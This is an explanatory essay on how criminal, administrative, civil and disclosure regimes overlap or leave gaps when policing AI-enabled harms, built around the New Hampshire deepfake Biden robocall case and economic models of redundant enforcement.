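# Gaps and Double Coverage When Several Enforcement Regimes Target Different AI Actors

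## The actors, the four kinds of legal duty, and one case that involved them all

Several public bodies and private parties enforce the law against harms from artificial intelligence (AI), and they do not always pursue the same target. When someone uses an AI tool to fake a voice or a photograph, a prosecutor may bring charges, a regulator may impose a fine, and the people harmed may sue. They may pursue the firm that built the tool, the person who used it, or the company that carried the fake to its audience. An enforcement regime is a body of rules together with the prosecutor, regulator, or private person who can enforce it.

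Nobody designs these regimes together, so their coverage is uneven. Double coverage occurs when two or more regimes reach the same actor for the same facts. A gap occurs when no regime reaches harmful conduct, or when a regime covers the conduct in law but cannot enforce its penalty. Unenforceable penalties count as gaps because a fine that nobody can collect leaves the wrongdoer about as free as if no rule existed.

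This untidiness may provide defense in depth, with several safeguards that catch what others miss, but it may also diffuse responsibility, with each party doing less because others share the duty.

### Who the actors are

The creator develops an AI system or the model inside it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024, calls this party the provider. The Act also counts a company as a provider if it has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with one. The Act also uses the term "deployer", but excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

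The distributor carries a system or its output to others. The Act defines the term much more narrowly, as a firm in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes the AI system itself available on the EU market. That includes a software reseller but not a telephone company that carries a cloned voice to ten thousand homes, because the company handles only the system's output. The wider sense is more useful for studying enforcement, since platforms, app stores and carriers are often easier to find than the person who made the harmful system or output.

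The user is the person who prompts a system, and may commit an offence by doing so. The Act has no separate term for this person. Someone who prompts a system at work is a deployer or acts for one. Private use at home carries no deployer's duties, though ordinary criminal law still applies. One company can also hold several roles. A firm that trains an image generator and runs it on its own social network is creator, deployer and distributor.

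### The four kinds of duty

These actors' legal duties are of four kinds: criminal, administrative, civil, and disclosure. The table shows the usual pattern, based mostly on American law, though individual statutes depart from it.

| Kind of duty | Who enforces it | Standard of proof | Remedy | Must the enforcer show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A public prosecutor | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Prison, fines, a criminal record | Depends on the offence; an attempt is often enough |
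| Administrative | A regulator or other agency | Lower; in the US usually a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Fines, orders to stop, compliance plans | Often not; breaking the rule is enough, sometimes with proof of intent |
| Civil | The injured person or organization, sometimes a public body | Preponderance of the evidence | Damages, court orders to stop | Usually yes, though a statute may fix a sum per violation without proof of loss |
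| Disclosure | Whoever the statute empowers: regulator, prosecutor or private person | That of the enforcer | That of the enforcer | No; the missing or false statement is itself the breach |

Unlike the other kinds of duty, which are named for the type of case that follows a breach, a disclosure duty is named for what the actor must do, which is to tell the public, a regulator or another firm something true. It therefore relies on other law for its enforcement. Laws that require firms to label AI-generated content are a recent example, and older ones include rules on who must identify themselves in a recorded political message.

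The harm column matters more than its position in the table suggests. An enforcer who must prove a loss needs a victim willing to come forward, and much AI-made deception does only a little harm to each of thousands of people. Enforcers who need to prove only intent or a false label can act on documents alone.

To show that there is a gap when nobody pursues an actor, one has to argue that the actor's conduct was harmful and that some regime should have reached it. The lack of enforcement is not enough, because the actor may have done nothing wrong, or nothing that legislators wanted to punish.

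### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters in the state. The message used a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's, but he had not recorded it. It urged voters to save their vote for the November election and told them that their votes would make no difference that Tuesday. The most detailed account of who did what is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcast services, issued eight months later.

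Steve Kramer, a political consultant based in New Orleans, came up with the idea for the calls. He wrote the script, including the word "malarkey" because Biden is known for using it, and emailed it on Saturday morning to a New Orleans street magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician used Eleven Labs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

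Kramer also needed a number to show on recipients' phones. Biden was not on the ballot because his party and the state had disagreed over the primary's date, so a group of local Democrats was asking voters to write in his name. Kramer found the cell phone number of the group's treasurer, a former state party chair, in its federal filings and told the calling firm to display it. Displaying a false number is known as spoofing. Angry and puzzled recipients began calling the treasurer that evening, and the treasurer spent the rest of the evening and all of Monday correcting the message for as many people as possible.

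The calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, used equipment belonging to Life Corporation, which was under the same ownership. Life sent the calls into the telephone network through originating carriers, including Lingo Telecom of Texas. The FCC and an industry tracing group followed the calls back from Lingo to Life, then to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. Kramer admitted responsibility in late February, three days after the magician went to the press.

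Under the definitions above, Eleven Labs was the creator and the magician was the user. Kramer fits best as the deployer because, although he never touched the software, the magician ran it on his instructions and for his purpose. Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo were distributors of the output. Even if the EU AI Act had applied in New Hampshire, those three companies would not have counted as distributors under it.

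### The prosecution

Prosecutors in several New Hampshire counties charged Kramer in 2024, and the courts combined the cases into one trial. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) lists the charges as 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison and each impersonation count up to one, for a theoretical maximum of 88 years. On June 13, 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer on all counts.

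Few of the facts were in dispute. Kramer testified that he had arranged the calls as a warning about AI, which he described as his one good deed of the year. His defense was that the statutes did not apply. According to Holly Ramer's Associated Press report, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, his lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, so the voter suppression law did not cover it. They also argued that he could not have impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary.

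Ramer wrote that jurors apparently agreed. That is a reasonable guess, but American juries give no reasons, and this one may have believed the story about a warning. If the legal argument did persuade the jurors, then a dispute over the primary calendar, unrelated to AI, was enough to put a confessed deepfake campaign outside the state's election crimes.

### The FCC's fine

The FCC used the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, under which the status of the primary did not matter. The Act makes it unlawful to cause a caller ID service to knowingly transmit misleading information with intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain something of value. The content of the message is not part of the offence, although the Commission treated the cloned voice as further evidence of intent. The Commission read "intent to defraud" as requiring a false statement of a material fact, knowledge that it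 is false, and an intent to deceive. It therefore did not need to find that anyone had been deceived or that any voter had stayed home.

The Commission started from $1,000 per unlawful call, as in earlier spoofing cases, and doubled that because it found the conduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. It then multiplied by 3,000, the number of calls whose records its staff had checked, to reach $6,000,000. The same rate applied to all 9,581 calls would have given a little over $19 million. Kramer acknowledged receiving the proposed fine in May 2024 and filed no defense. The Commission adopted the final order on September 26, 2024, over one commissioner's dissent.

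Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, warned such callers that "we will find you and you will pay." *$6 Million Fine Confirmed for Consultant Behind Election-Related Robocalls*, in the trade publication In Compliance Magazine, reported that Kramer would have to pay by the end of October or face the Justice Department. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and the news service The Center Square was still reporting his refusal in November 2025. No published report shows that he has since paid or that the Justice Department has sued him for the money, but either may have happened without being reported.

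His refusal turns out to have been lawful. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, two telephone companies argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that FCC fines violate the constitutional right to a jury trial. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the fines by eight votes to one, on the ground that they create no obligation to pay. A fine of this type accrues no interest, the FCC has no power to collect it, and the FCC may not hold non-payment against the recipient in its other proceedings. Only the Justice Department can turn the order into a debt, by suing within five years and proving the whole case from the beginning, before a jury if the defendant wants one.

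The FCC's order provides for this route if Kramer does not pay, so the government has until about the end of September 2029 to sue. It does sometimes bring such suits. Law360's *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller* covered one against a Montana white supremacist who had ignored a fine for thousands of racist calls. But the agency that investigated no longer decides whether to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that the Justice Department may decline to sue even where an agency has found a violation, because it has its own budget and priorities. It also predicts that more recipients will refuse to pay now that the Court has explained that they may.

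### The carrier that vouched for the calls

Lingo's part in the case concerned a disclosure duty. US carriers have to authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN. The first carrier in a call's path attaches a digital signature with a grade, which later carriers use to judge how much to trust the displayed number. The FCC's *Order* (2024) on Lingo explains the grades. An A means that the carrier put the call on the network, has an authenticated relationship with the customer, and has verified the customer's association with the number. A B means that the carrier knows the customer but has not verified that association. A C means that the carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when traffic arrives through an international gateway.

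Lingo completed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls and graded them all A. Its policy was to give an A to calls showing numbers that it had assigned to the customer. Customers such as Life could also buy a type of connection that let them display other carriers' numbers, and Lingo gave those calls an A too if the customer certified that it would identify its own clients and had verified their numbers. Life had certified this. Lingo also relied on past background checks and 16 years of Life's traffic, and made no other checks. None of the firms that passed along the assurance about the number had asked its real owner.

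The FCC acted against Lingo faster than against anyone else. On February 6, 2024, sixteen days after the calls, it ordered the company to stop originating illegal traffic. The same day, it told every other US carrier that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without liability if Lingo failed to fix the problem within 48 hours. For a telephone company, that threat is probably worse than a fine. In May the Commission proposed a $2,000,000 penalty, and in August Lingo settled for $1,000,000 and a three-year compliance plan. Lingo may now give an A only to numbers that it has itself supplied to the caller.

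Lingo agreed to pay $100,000 within thirty days and three installments of $300,000 over the following year. It accepted that the full $1 million was a legal debt from the day of signing, with interest and collection costs if it defaulted. Oddly, this left Lingo, which cooperated, with an enforceable debt, while the FCC for now cannot collect the fine from Kramer, who filed no defense.

Life, whose certification had been wrong, paid the FCC nothing. New Hampshire's attorney general and a task force of state attorneys general each sent it a cease-and-desist demand, and public enforcement against it went no further. The signing rule that the FCC applied covers the carrier that attaches the signature, not the customer whose certification the carrier relied on.

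### The voters' lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, a civic organization that registers and informs voters, sued Kramer, Lingo, Life, and Voice Broadcasting. Its New Hampshire branch and three people who had received the call were also plaintiffs. They relied on the Voting Rights Act, which forbids attempts to intimidate voters, on the federal statute against unsolicited calls with artificial voices, and on two New Hampshire election laws. One of the state laws imposes a disclosure duty, requiring a prerecorded political message to identify who is behind it and who is paying for it.

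The companies settled, with Lingo leaving the case in March 2025. Two months later the court approved a consent judgment in which Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" (quoted in League of Women Voters, *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*). They promised not to transmit such messages and to adopt a compliance plan. The League announced no payment, and each side bore its own costs (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025).

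Kramer never appeared, so the plaintiffs asked for judgment by default. In October, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc calculated the damages in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Each of the three voters was entitled to $500 under the federal calling statute and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Saint-Marc tripled that $2,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, which brought each award to $7,500 and the total to $22,500. She also drafted a nationwide injunction that bars Kramer from specified kinds of deceptive election calls. On November 20, District Judge Steven McAuliffe approved the awards and the injunction in the court's *Order* (2025).

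The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had recorded in an earlier ruling that all three voters recognized the call as fake and voted anyway. They could still collect because the statutes set a fixed sum for each violation. Thousands of other households received the same message and apparently had much the same claim, but only these three people brought it. The treasurer whose phone number Kramer had used gave evidence for the plaintiffs but was not one of them, and received nothing.

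The lawsuit is also the clearest example of one regime helping another. Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's findings as "persuasive evidence" that Kramer had acted knowingly. Those findings would carry no weight before a jury in a collection suit, but here they supported tripling three people's damages. Saint-Marc also noted that Kramer's acquittal did not preclude civil claims under different statutes with a lower burden of proof.

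The judgment still had weaknesses. Courts disagree over whether private parties may sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act, and Saint-Marc assumed without deciding that they may. Because the defendant had defaulted, no one contested the point. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (December 2025) suggests that collecting has not gone smoothly either.

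### The actors set against the regimes

Neither the magician nor Eleven Labs was a target of these proceedings. The magician gave the FCC messages and payment records, and gave the League's side a sworn declaration. Kramer said the magician had not known how Kramer would use the recording. The FCC named Eleven Labs as the maker of the software but recorded no action against it, and the voters did not sue it.

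In the table, "Doubled" marks a cell where at least one other regime pursued the same actor over the same calls, and "Empty" marks a cell where nobody acted.

| Actor | Criminal | Administrative | Civil | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer (deployer) | Doubled: 22 counts, acquitted on all | Doubled: $6,000,000 fine, no known payment | Doubled: $22,500 in damages and a nationwide injunction, by default | Doubled: message without the required identification, pursued within the civil suit |
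| The magician (user) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Eleven Labs (creator) | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life (distributors) | Empty | Doubled: cease-and-desist demands to Life, no fine | Doubled: consent judgment and compliance plan | Empty: no penalty for Life's certification |
| Lingo Telecom (distributor) | Empty | Doubled: $1,000,000 settlement and compliance plan | Doubled: claims settled and dismissed | Doubled: false A grades, pursued within the FCC's case |

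Kramer's case is the best argument for layering. If New Hampshire's election crimes had been the only law available, his acquittal in June 2025 would have left no finding against him anywhere. The other regimes depended on different elements, a false caller ID number in one and an artificial voice in the other, so the weakness that may have caused the prosecution to fail did not affect them. He did not contest the proposed fine or the lawsuit, so neither the FCC nor the federal court had to consider whether the penalties could lawfully be combined.

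The penalties in the same row total $6,022,500, but Kramer is not known to have paid any of it. His open refusal to comply seems to have been enough to frustrate both the regulator's fine and the civil judgment, so the two were hardly independent ways of making him pay. He did appear for the criminal trial, where he faced prison, and it was the only proceeding he won.

It is harder to say whether the empty rows are gaps. The statutes all concerned calls, caller ID or voters, and none dealt with cloning a person's voice without consent. They therefore almost inevitably left out the company that supplied the tool and the magician who spent about an hour using it. One can argue that this is right, because he says he was kept in the dark and a general-purpose tool has many honest uses, or equally that the creator was best placed to stop the fake president's message before 9,581 calls were placed.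 No enforcer had to decide between these views. A less visible blank concerns the 5,603 calls that Lingo did not complete. Some may never have connected, and others may have gone through other carriers, though the FCC's orders name none.

Somebody was held responsible for the deepfake several times over, but the proceedings mostly did not make up for one another's weaknesses. A telephone company that had trusted a customer of 16 years owed the largest enforceable debt. It is unclear from the table whether these overlapping proceedings protect people or create confusion.

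## Models of when extra enforcers help and when they do not

In 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau defended having two agencies do the same job, which government reformers regarded as waste. Engineers build spare parts into machines because a machine with spares can be more reliable than any of its components, and Landau thought public administration could gain reliability in the same way. In enforcement, a second agency may catch a wrongdoer whom the first has missed.

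If three enforcers each catch 30% of violations and work independently, a violation escapes only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Together they catch the other 65.7%, more than twice as many as one would catch alone. In general, n independent enforcers who each catch a share p of violations catch 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ between them.

The gain disappears if all three enforcers miss the same cases, because together they then catch only 30%. It also disappears if they work independently but each lowers its catch rate to 10% because the others exist. Together they then catch 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, less than one enforcer working alone. The table adds two more arrangements and shows how often the enforcers collide.

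| Arrangement | Violations that at least one enforcer catches | Violations that two or more catch | Penalties per 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer at 30% | 30.0% | 0% | 30 |
| Three independent enforcers at 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 90 |
| Three at 30%, with half of all violations beyond everyone's reach | 46.8% | 32.4% | 90 |
| Three at 30% that miss the same cases | 30.0% | 30.0% | 90 |
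| Three independent enforcers at 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 30 |
| Three at 30% that never take the same case | 90.0% | 0% | 90 |

Independent enforcers will sometimes catch the same violator. If three enforcers each catch 30% of violators independently, about a third of the violators caught face at least two of them. The more their blind spots overlap, the fewer violators they catch in total and the more often they catch the same ones. When the blind spots are identical, all three penalize the same 30% of violators and the other 70% go unpunished. Shared blind spots can therefore make complaints about piling on and complaints about gaps both true of the same field.

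Three enforcers do worse than one only if each one's catch rate falls below 11.2%. If each halved its rate from 30% to 15%, the three together would still catch 38.6%.

### Why enforcers miss the same cases

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the multiplication to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. If one part has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, two independent parts have a 0.00000001 chance of both failing. Independence means that one part's failure does not change the chance that the other will fail, and it breaks down easily. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. In 1989 shrapnel from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10, although each had its own pumps, power sources and fluid. In 1996 a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket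 and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both received a number too large for them to handle.

Several enforcers can fail for the same reason. They may wait for the same complaint, rely on the same investigators, or apply statutes that depend on the same disputed word. A defendant who is abroad or has no money defeats them all. Steve Kramer's refusal to pay also defeated both money penalties in the New Hampshire case. If half of all violators cannot be made to pay, three independent enforcers who together catch 65.7% of violations will collect in about 33% of them, hardly better than one enforcer who catches 30% and always collects.

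Downer describes two further weaknesses that the formula leaves out. The first is that a spare part can fail unnoticed while it sits idle, as US aviation officials feared in 1995 about a reserve component in the Boeing 737's rudder control. An enforcement power unused for a decade has the same weakness, since its staff may have left and nobody knows whether a court will uphold it. The second is that a spare part needs some mechanism to bring it into use, and a spare for that mechanism would require yet another mechanism to choose between the two. The Justice Department plays this role for the FCC's fines, because every fine that a defendant refuses to pay has to go through it, however many investigators the FCC hires.

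### Why enforcers relax

An agency may do less when others share its task. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models this as a game in which a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Extra agencies can help a principal whose aims the agencies do not share. They help less if even one agency is already close to the principal's view, and several agencies may then be less effective than one because each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Ting also finds that the principal may not need redundancy if she can end an agency's jurisdiction, presumably because that threat disciplines the agency as a rival would.

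A simple game that economists call the volunteer's dilemma shows how adding agencies can reduce enforcement. Suppose each agency values having a case brought, whether by itself or by another agency, at twice the cost of bringing it. A lone agency always acts. If two agencies cannot agree on who will act, each stays out half the time in the symmetric equilibrium, so nobody acts in a quarter of cases. With three agencies, nobody acts in 35% of cases. The problem disappears if the agencies agree beforehand which of them will bring the case.

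The result also depends on effort being all or nothing. Suppose instead that an agency can choose any catch rate, at a cost that rises with the square of the rate, and that on its own it would choose 30%. Three such agencies would free-ride on one another and choose about 19.5% each, but together they would catch about 48%, so the public would still be better off with three agencies than with one.

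A fall to 10% is plausible if the agencies must also split the reward. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams that divide all their output among the members, where the joint output is visible but nobody can observe how hard each member works. No such division can induce everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team. Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. When output falls, nobody can tell who slacked, so the sharing rule has to cut every member's pay by at least what a slacker would save by working less. At the best level of effort, a slacker saves about as much as the team loses in output, so the cuts in a team of n members must add up to about n times the lost output. But when members divide the output exactly, the cuts add up to only the lost output, which is enough only for a team of one.

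Suppose that each unit of effort produces one unit of output and that effort a costs an agency a²/2. An agency that keeps all the credit chooses an effort of 1. Three agencies that share the credit equally each choose an effort of 1/3, so their joint output is also 1. If a lone agency's catch rate is 30%, each of the three has a rate of 10%, and their combined rate is 27.1% because they catch a few of the same cases.

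Holmström's remedy is an outsider who is willing to break the budget. In Border's version, every member receives a fixed bonus if the team reaches the best output and nothing otherwise. A legislature could imitate this by cutting every agency's funds whenever their joint record fell short, though it seems unlikely to do so for long. The scheme has a second equilibrium in which everyone expects the team to miss the target and nobody works.

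Holmström's assumption that effort is hidden fits the early work of an investigation much better than it fits a finished case. Agencies sign their own complaints and announce their own fines, so credit for a finished case is fairly easy to assign. Outsiders don't see who read the consumer complaints, tested the product or telephoned a victim, so free-riding should be worst at this early stage.

William Buzbee, a legal scholar, developed the theory of the regulatory commons to explain why regulators may never act on social problems that cross the boundaries of several agencies. An agency that takes on such a problem can expect little political credit, and other agencies, which it cannot control, may make its rules ineffective. An agency that does nothing runs little risk, because voters will probably not blame any one regulator for a problem that many tolerated. On this theory, a field may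 be regulated less when many agencies have partial authority over it than when a single agency is responsible for it.

Buzbee contrasts this prediction with theories, many from public choice economics, that expect regulators to regulate too much. Both may be right about different harms. Enforcers will probably crowd into a scandal with a named culprit, because the first to act gets credit, but they get very little credit for addressing small losses spread over thousands of people. The empty row for Eleven Labs in the New Hampshire case is weak evidence for Buzbee's theory, because a regulatory commons requires regulators who could act but don't, and none of the statutes that enforcers used there covered voice cloning.

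Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, examined relaxing and common failure together in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts had urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could reduce security because each new recruit might be an insider working for the attackers, guards might leave the watching to one another, and managers who felt safer might take greater risks. The second of these problems resembles the New Hampshire case, in which each telephone company trusted another's assurance about the caller's number.

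*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, pointed out that his numbers depend heavily on his assumptions. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise work independently, two are 84% effective together, five are 56% effective, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead multiplied the guards' effectiveness by 0.85 for each one added. Total effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. Bunn considered this version more plausible because people experienced in guarding such places employ many guards.

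Bunn also described a case in which adding guards makes each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a small regulator may be reluctant to take on a company with many times its budget, and a second enforcer may persuade it to open a case. No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks.

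A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) narrows the disagreement a little. Insider threats alone made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not make security fall as guards were added, but it left the system more exposed to an insider. The first result depends on an assumption, stated in an earlier conference version, that managers keep hiring guards while their capacity to supervise them stays the same. The enforcement counterpart would be a government that keeps creating authorities without giving anyone the means to coordinate them.

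### Lawsuits and safety rules together

The enforcers in these models all do the same job, but lawsuits and safety rules differ, since a lawsuit makes a firm pay after it has done harm and a safety rule sets in advance how careful it must be. Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) is the standard analysis of combining the two. In it, a firm spends x on care and has a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

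Liability falls short because victims may not sue and defendants may not be able to pay. If q is the chance of a suit and y is everything the firm owns, the firm minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), and so takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h. Regulation falls short because the regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is. It sets one standard suited to the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones.

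An invented example shows how the best arrangement shifts. Three firms could cause harm of $4 million, $25 million and $100 million respectively, and each could pay in full for the harm it causes. A firm that spends $x million on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x). If each firm spent the amount that minimizes the sum of its care and expected harm, the total for all three would be $31.0 million.

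| Chance that a victim sues | Total cost, liability alone | Total cost, regulation alone | Total cost, best combination | Best required spending in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $31.0m | $36.3m | $31.0m | None |
| 50% | $33.1m | $36.3m | $32.8m | $1.0m |
| 25% | $39.5m | $36.3m | $36.3m | $5.6m |

When victims always sue, liability alone works perfectly because each firm knows its own risk. When they sue half the time, combining liability with a standard works best. A $1 million standard makes the safest firm careful enough, and the threat of lawsuits leads the other two to go well beyond it. When only a quarter sue, the best standard is $5.6 million, the same as it would be without lawsuits, and liability adds nothing. Shavell proved that these three outcomes can arise in general, and that when a combination is best, the best standard is lower than it would be without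 lawsuits.

In an extension, Shavell assumed that the regulator knows something about a hazard that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, lawsuits will not make them careful enough, even when every victim sues and every defendant can pay. This is a reason for rules about new technologies. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) adds administrative cost to the considerations that should guide the choice between liability and regulation.

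The New Hampshire figures are at or below the bottom of the table. Three voters sued over 9,581 calls, and the main defendant has not paid. Regulation in Shavell's model requires a firm to meet a standard before it may operate, so the model's case for regulation does not extend to FCC fines. A fine after the event depends on detection and on the defendant's assets, as damages do, which makes it a second kind of liability for this purpose. The FCC's threat to let every other carrier refuse Lingo's traffic was much closer to regulation in that sense.

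Uncertainty about the law is another reason to combine liability with safety regulation. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, assumed that every victim sues and every defendant can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court later finds its care inadequate, so it has to guess how much care the court will require. At care level x, its expected cost is C(x) + R(x)A(x), where C is the cost of care, A is the expected cost of accidents, and R is the chance that the court will find the care inadequate.

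At the level of care that is best for society, the firm has a reason to do less, because it pays the whole cost of extra care but bears the accident cost only with probability R. It also has a reason to do more, because extra care lowers R. The firm takes too much care when the legal line is nearly certain, since a little extra care then lowers R sharply, and too little when the line is very vague, since extra care then barely lowers R. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a field with a vague line, and much of AI law probably has one too. A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall in care, and it should be lower than it would be if the regulator acted alone.

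Kolstad and colleagues published the model in 1990 in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (*American Economic Review*). In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated its central result as a conjecture and supplied a further mild assumption that the result needs. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for accidents such as deaths, where no payment fully compensates the victim and potential victims can limit their own exposure.

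All this supports combining regimes, but only if each is made weaker than it would be alone, a condition legislatures seldom meet. *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the law professor Matthew Turk, calls two rules complements if each works better alongside the other, and substitutes if each loses some of its value. Agencies usually weigh the costs and benefits of one rule at a time, so they miss these interactions. Turk notes that after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act directed American agencies to write nearly 400 rules.

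### The case for overlap and the case against it

In 2000, the legal scholar Colin Scott described overlap more favorably, as extended accountability. In the traditional view, a public body answers upward, to ministers, parliament and the courts. Scott added accountability sideways, to bodies at the same level, and downward, to markets and individuals. He distinguished two forms. In redundancy, overlapping mechanisms make each one less important, because another can act if it fails. In interdependence, each body needs something another holds, such as information or legal authority, and has to justify itself to get it.

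De Hert and Hajduk (2024), in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, apply this to the European Union's digital laws, which have added new enforcers alongside the data protection authorities. The authorities lack the resources to handle every case, so they pick some as examples and leave many matters poorly enforced. De Hert and Hajduk argue that competition, consumer and cybersecurity regulators can address some of these matters with tools that data protection law lacks. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an active regulator may shame a passive one into acting.

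The free-riding models predict the opposite of that last suggestion. Which effect is stronger depends on whether outsiders can compare the authorities. If journalists and legislators can see that one regulator acted on a complaint and another ignored the same one, authorities face real pressure to act. If complaints are confidential, each authority can assume that another is handling the matter, and none will be embarrassed by failing to act.

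The detection arithmetic shows that Scott's two forms, redundancy and interdependence, also work against each other. Redundancy is most valuable when enforcers are independent, but interdependence ties them together. An authority that has to wait for a colleague's interpretation inherits the colleague's delays and mistakes. Cooperation may still be worth the loss, because it spares firms contradictory orders and lets authorities avoid duplicate cases. The highest catch rate in the table, 90%, comes from three enforcers who never take the same case, which is why the traditional demand for precise boundaries between public bodies is attractive. Such boundaries require each harm to fall clearly on one side of a line, but De Hert and Hajduk argue that the EU's digital laws overlap in their subject matter. In 2024 the European Commission was investigating Meta's "pay or consent" model under one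 law while national data protection authorities were examining it under another.

De Hert and Hajduk do not promise that the arrangement will work better, and they describe it partly as an experiment. They also repeat Scott's warnings that regulated interests may capture the bodies in such a network and that nobody can say precisely when redundancy becomes excessive. They commend a provision in NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, that bars the cybersecurity authority from fining a company if a data protection authority has already fined it for the same conduct. The provision keeps both investigators and removes one penalty, but the directive does not explain how to decide whether the conduct is the same. The quality of the outcome also depends on whoever fines first, even if that fine is small.

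Two further arguments for overlap do not depend on catching more violators. Turk compares overlap to diversifying investments, because a legislature that does not know which rule will work should not rely on only one. That advantage disappears if the rules would all fail in the same conditions. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, uses a formal model to argue that overlapping agencies of unequal capacity can serve voters by making it easier to hold politicians to account.

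The law professor Amanda Rose has raised the opposite concern, over-deterrence, about American securities fraud, where the federal regulator, prosecutors, state officials and private class actions can all pursue the same misstatement. Economists usually recommend a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a violation does $1 million of harm and one enforcer catches 30% of violations, the recommended fine is about $3.3 million, so that the violator pays $1 million on average. If three enforcers each catch 30% and each imposes that fine without regard to the others, the expected penalty is $3 million. Firms may respond by avoiding useful and lawful conduct near the line, such as making honest forecasts that might turn out wrong. If all three enforcers relax to 10% and the fine stays the same, the expected penalty returns to $1 million, so free-riding can undo over-deterrence.

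Extra enforcers also increase false accusations. If each of three independent enforcers wrongly pursues 5% of innocent firms, 14.3% of innocent firms will face at least one of them. Von Neumann avoided this problem in his computer design by having several machines process the same data and accepting the majority's answer, but any one enforcer can bring a case alone. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut wrongful cases to 0.7%, but if each enforcer catches 30% of real violations, they would together catch only 21.6%. Landau's analogy therefore fits missed violations better than mistaken ones, because overlap can make up for a regulator who fails to act but does not by itself restrain one who should not have acted.

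The over-deterrence argument assumes that defendants pay what enforcers demand, so it applies well to a listed company with assets and a reputation but hardly at all to a defendant like Kramer. It also assumes that enforcers do not adjust for one another's penalties. An enforcer who knows of an earlier fine can deduct it, so better information reduces over-deterrence without removing any enforcer's powers.

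Both kinds of mistake mostly hurt someone other than the enforcer. When an agency enforces too much, it pays its own investigators, but the firm pays for lawyers and for precautions it did not need. When the agency does nothing, the people harmed bear the loss. An agency may therefore do too much when a case is cheap and brings publicity, and too little when it is expensive and obscure. Adding agencies with the same incentives will make both problems worse.

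### Signs that tell defense in depth from diffusion

The models predict the direction of these effects better than their size. Measuring the size takes laboratory tests of shared blame and studies of what overlap costs firms. The models also suggest what to look for in an enforcement record.

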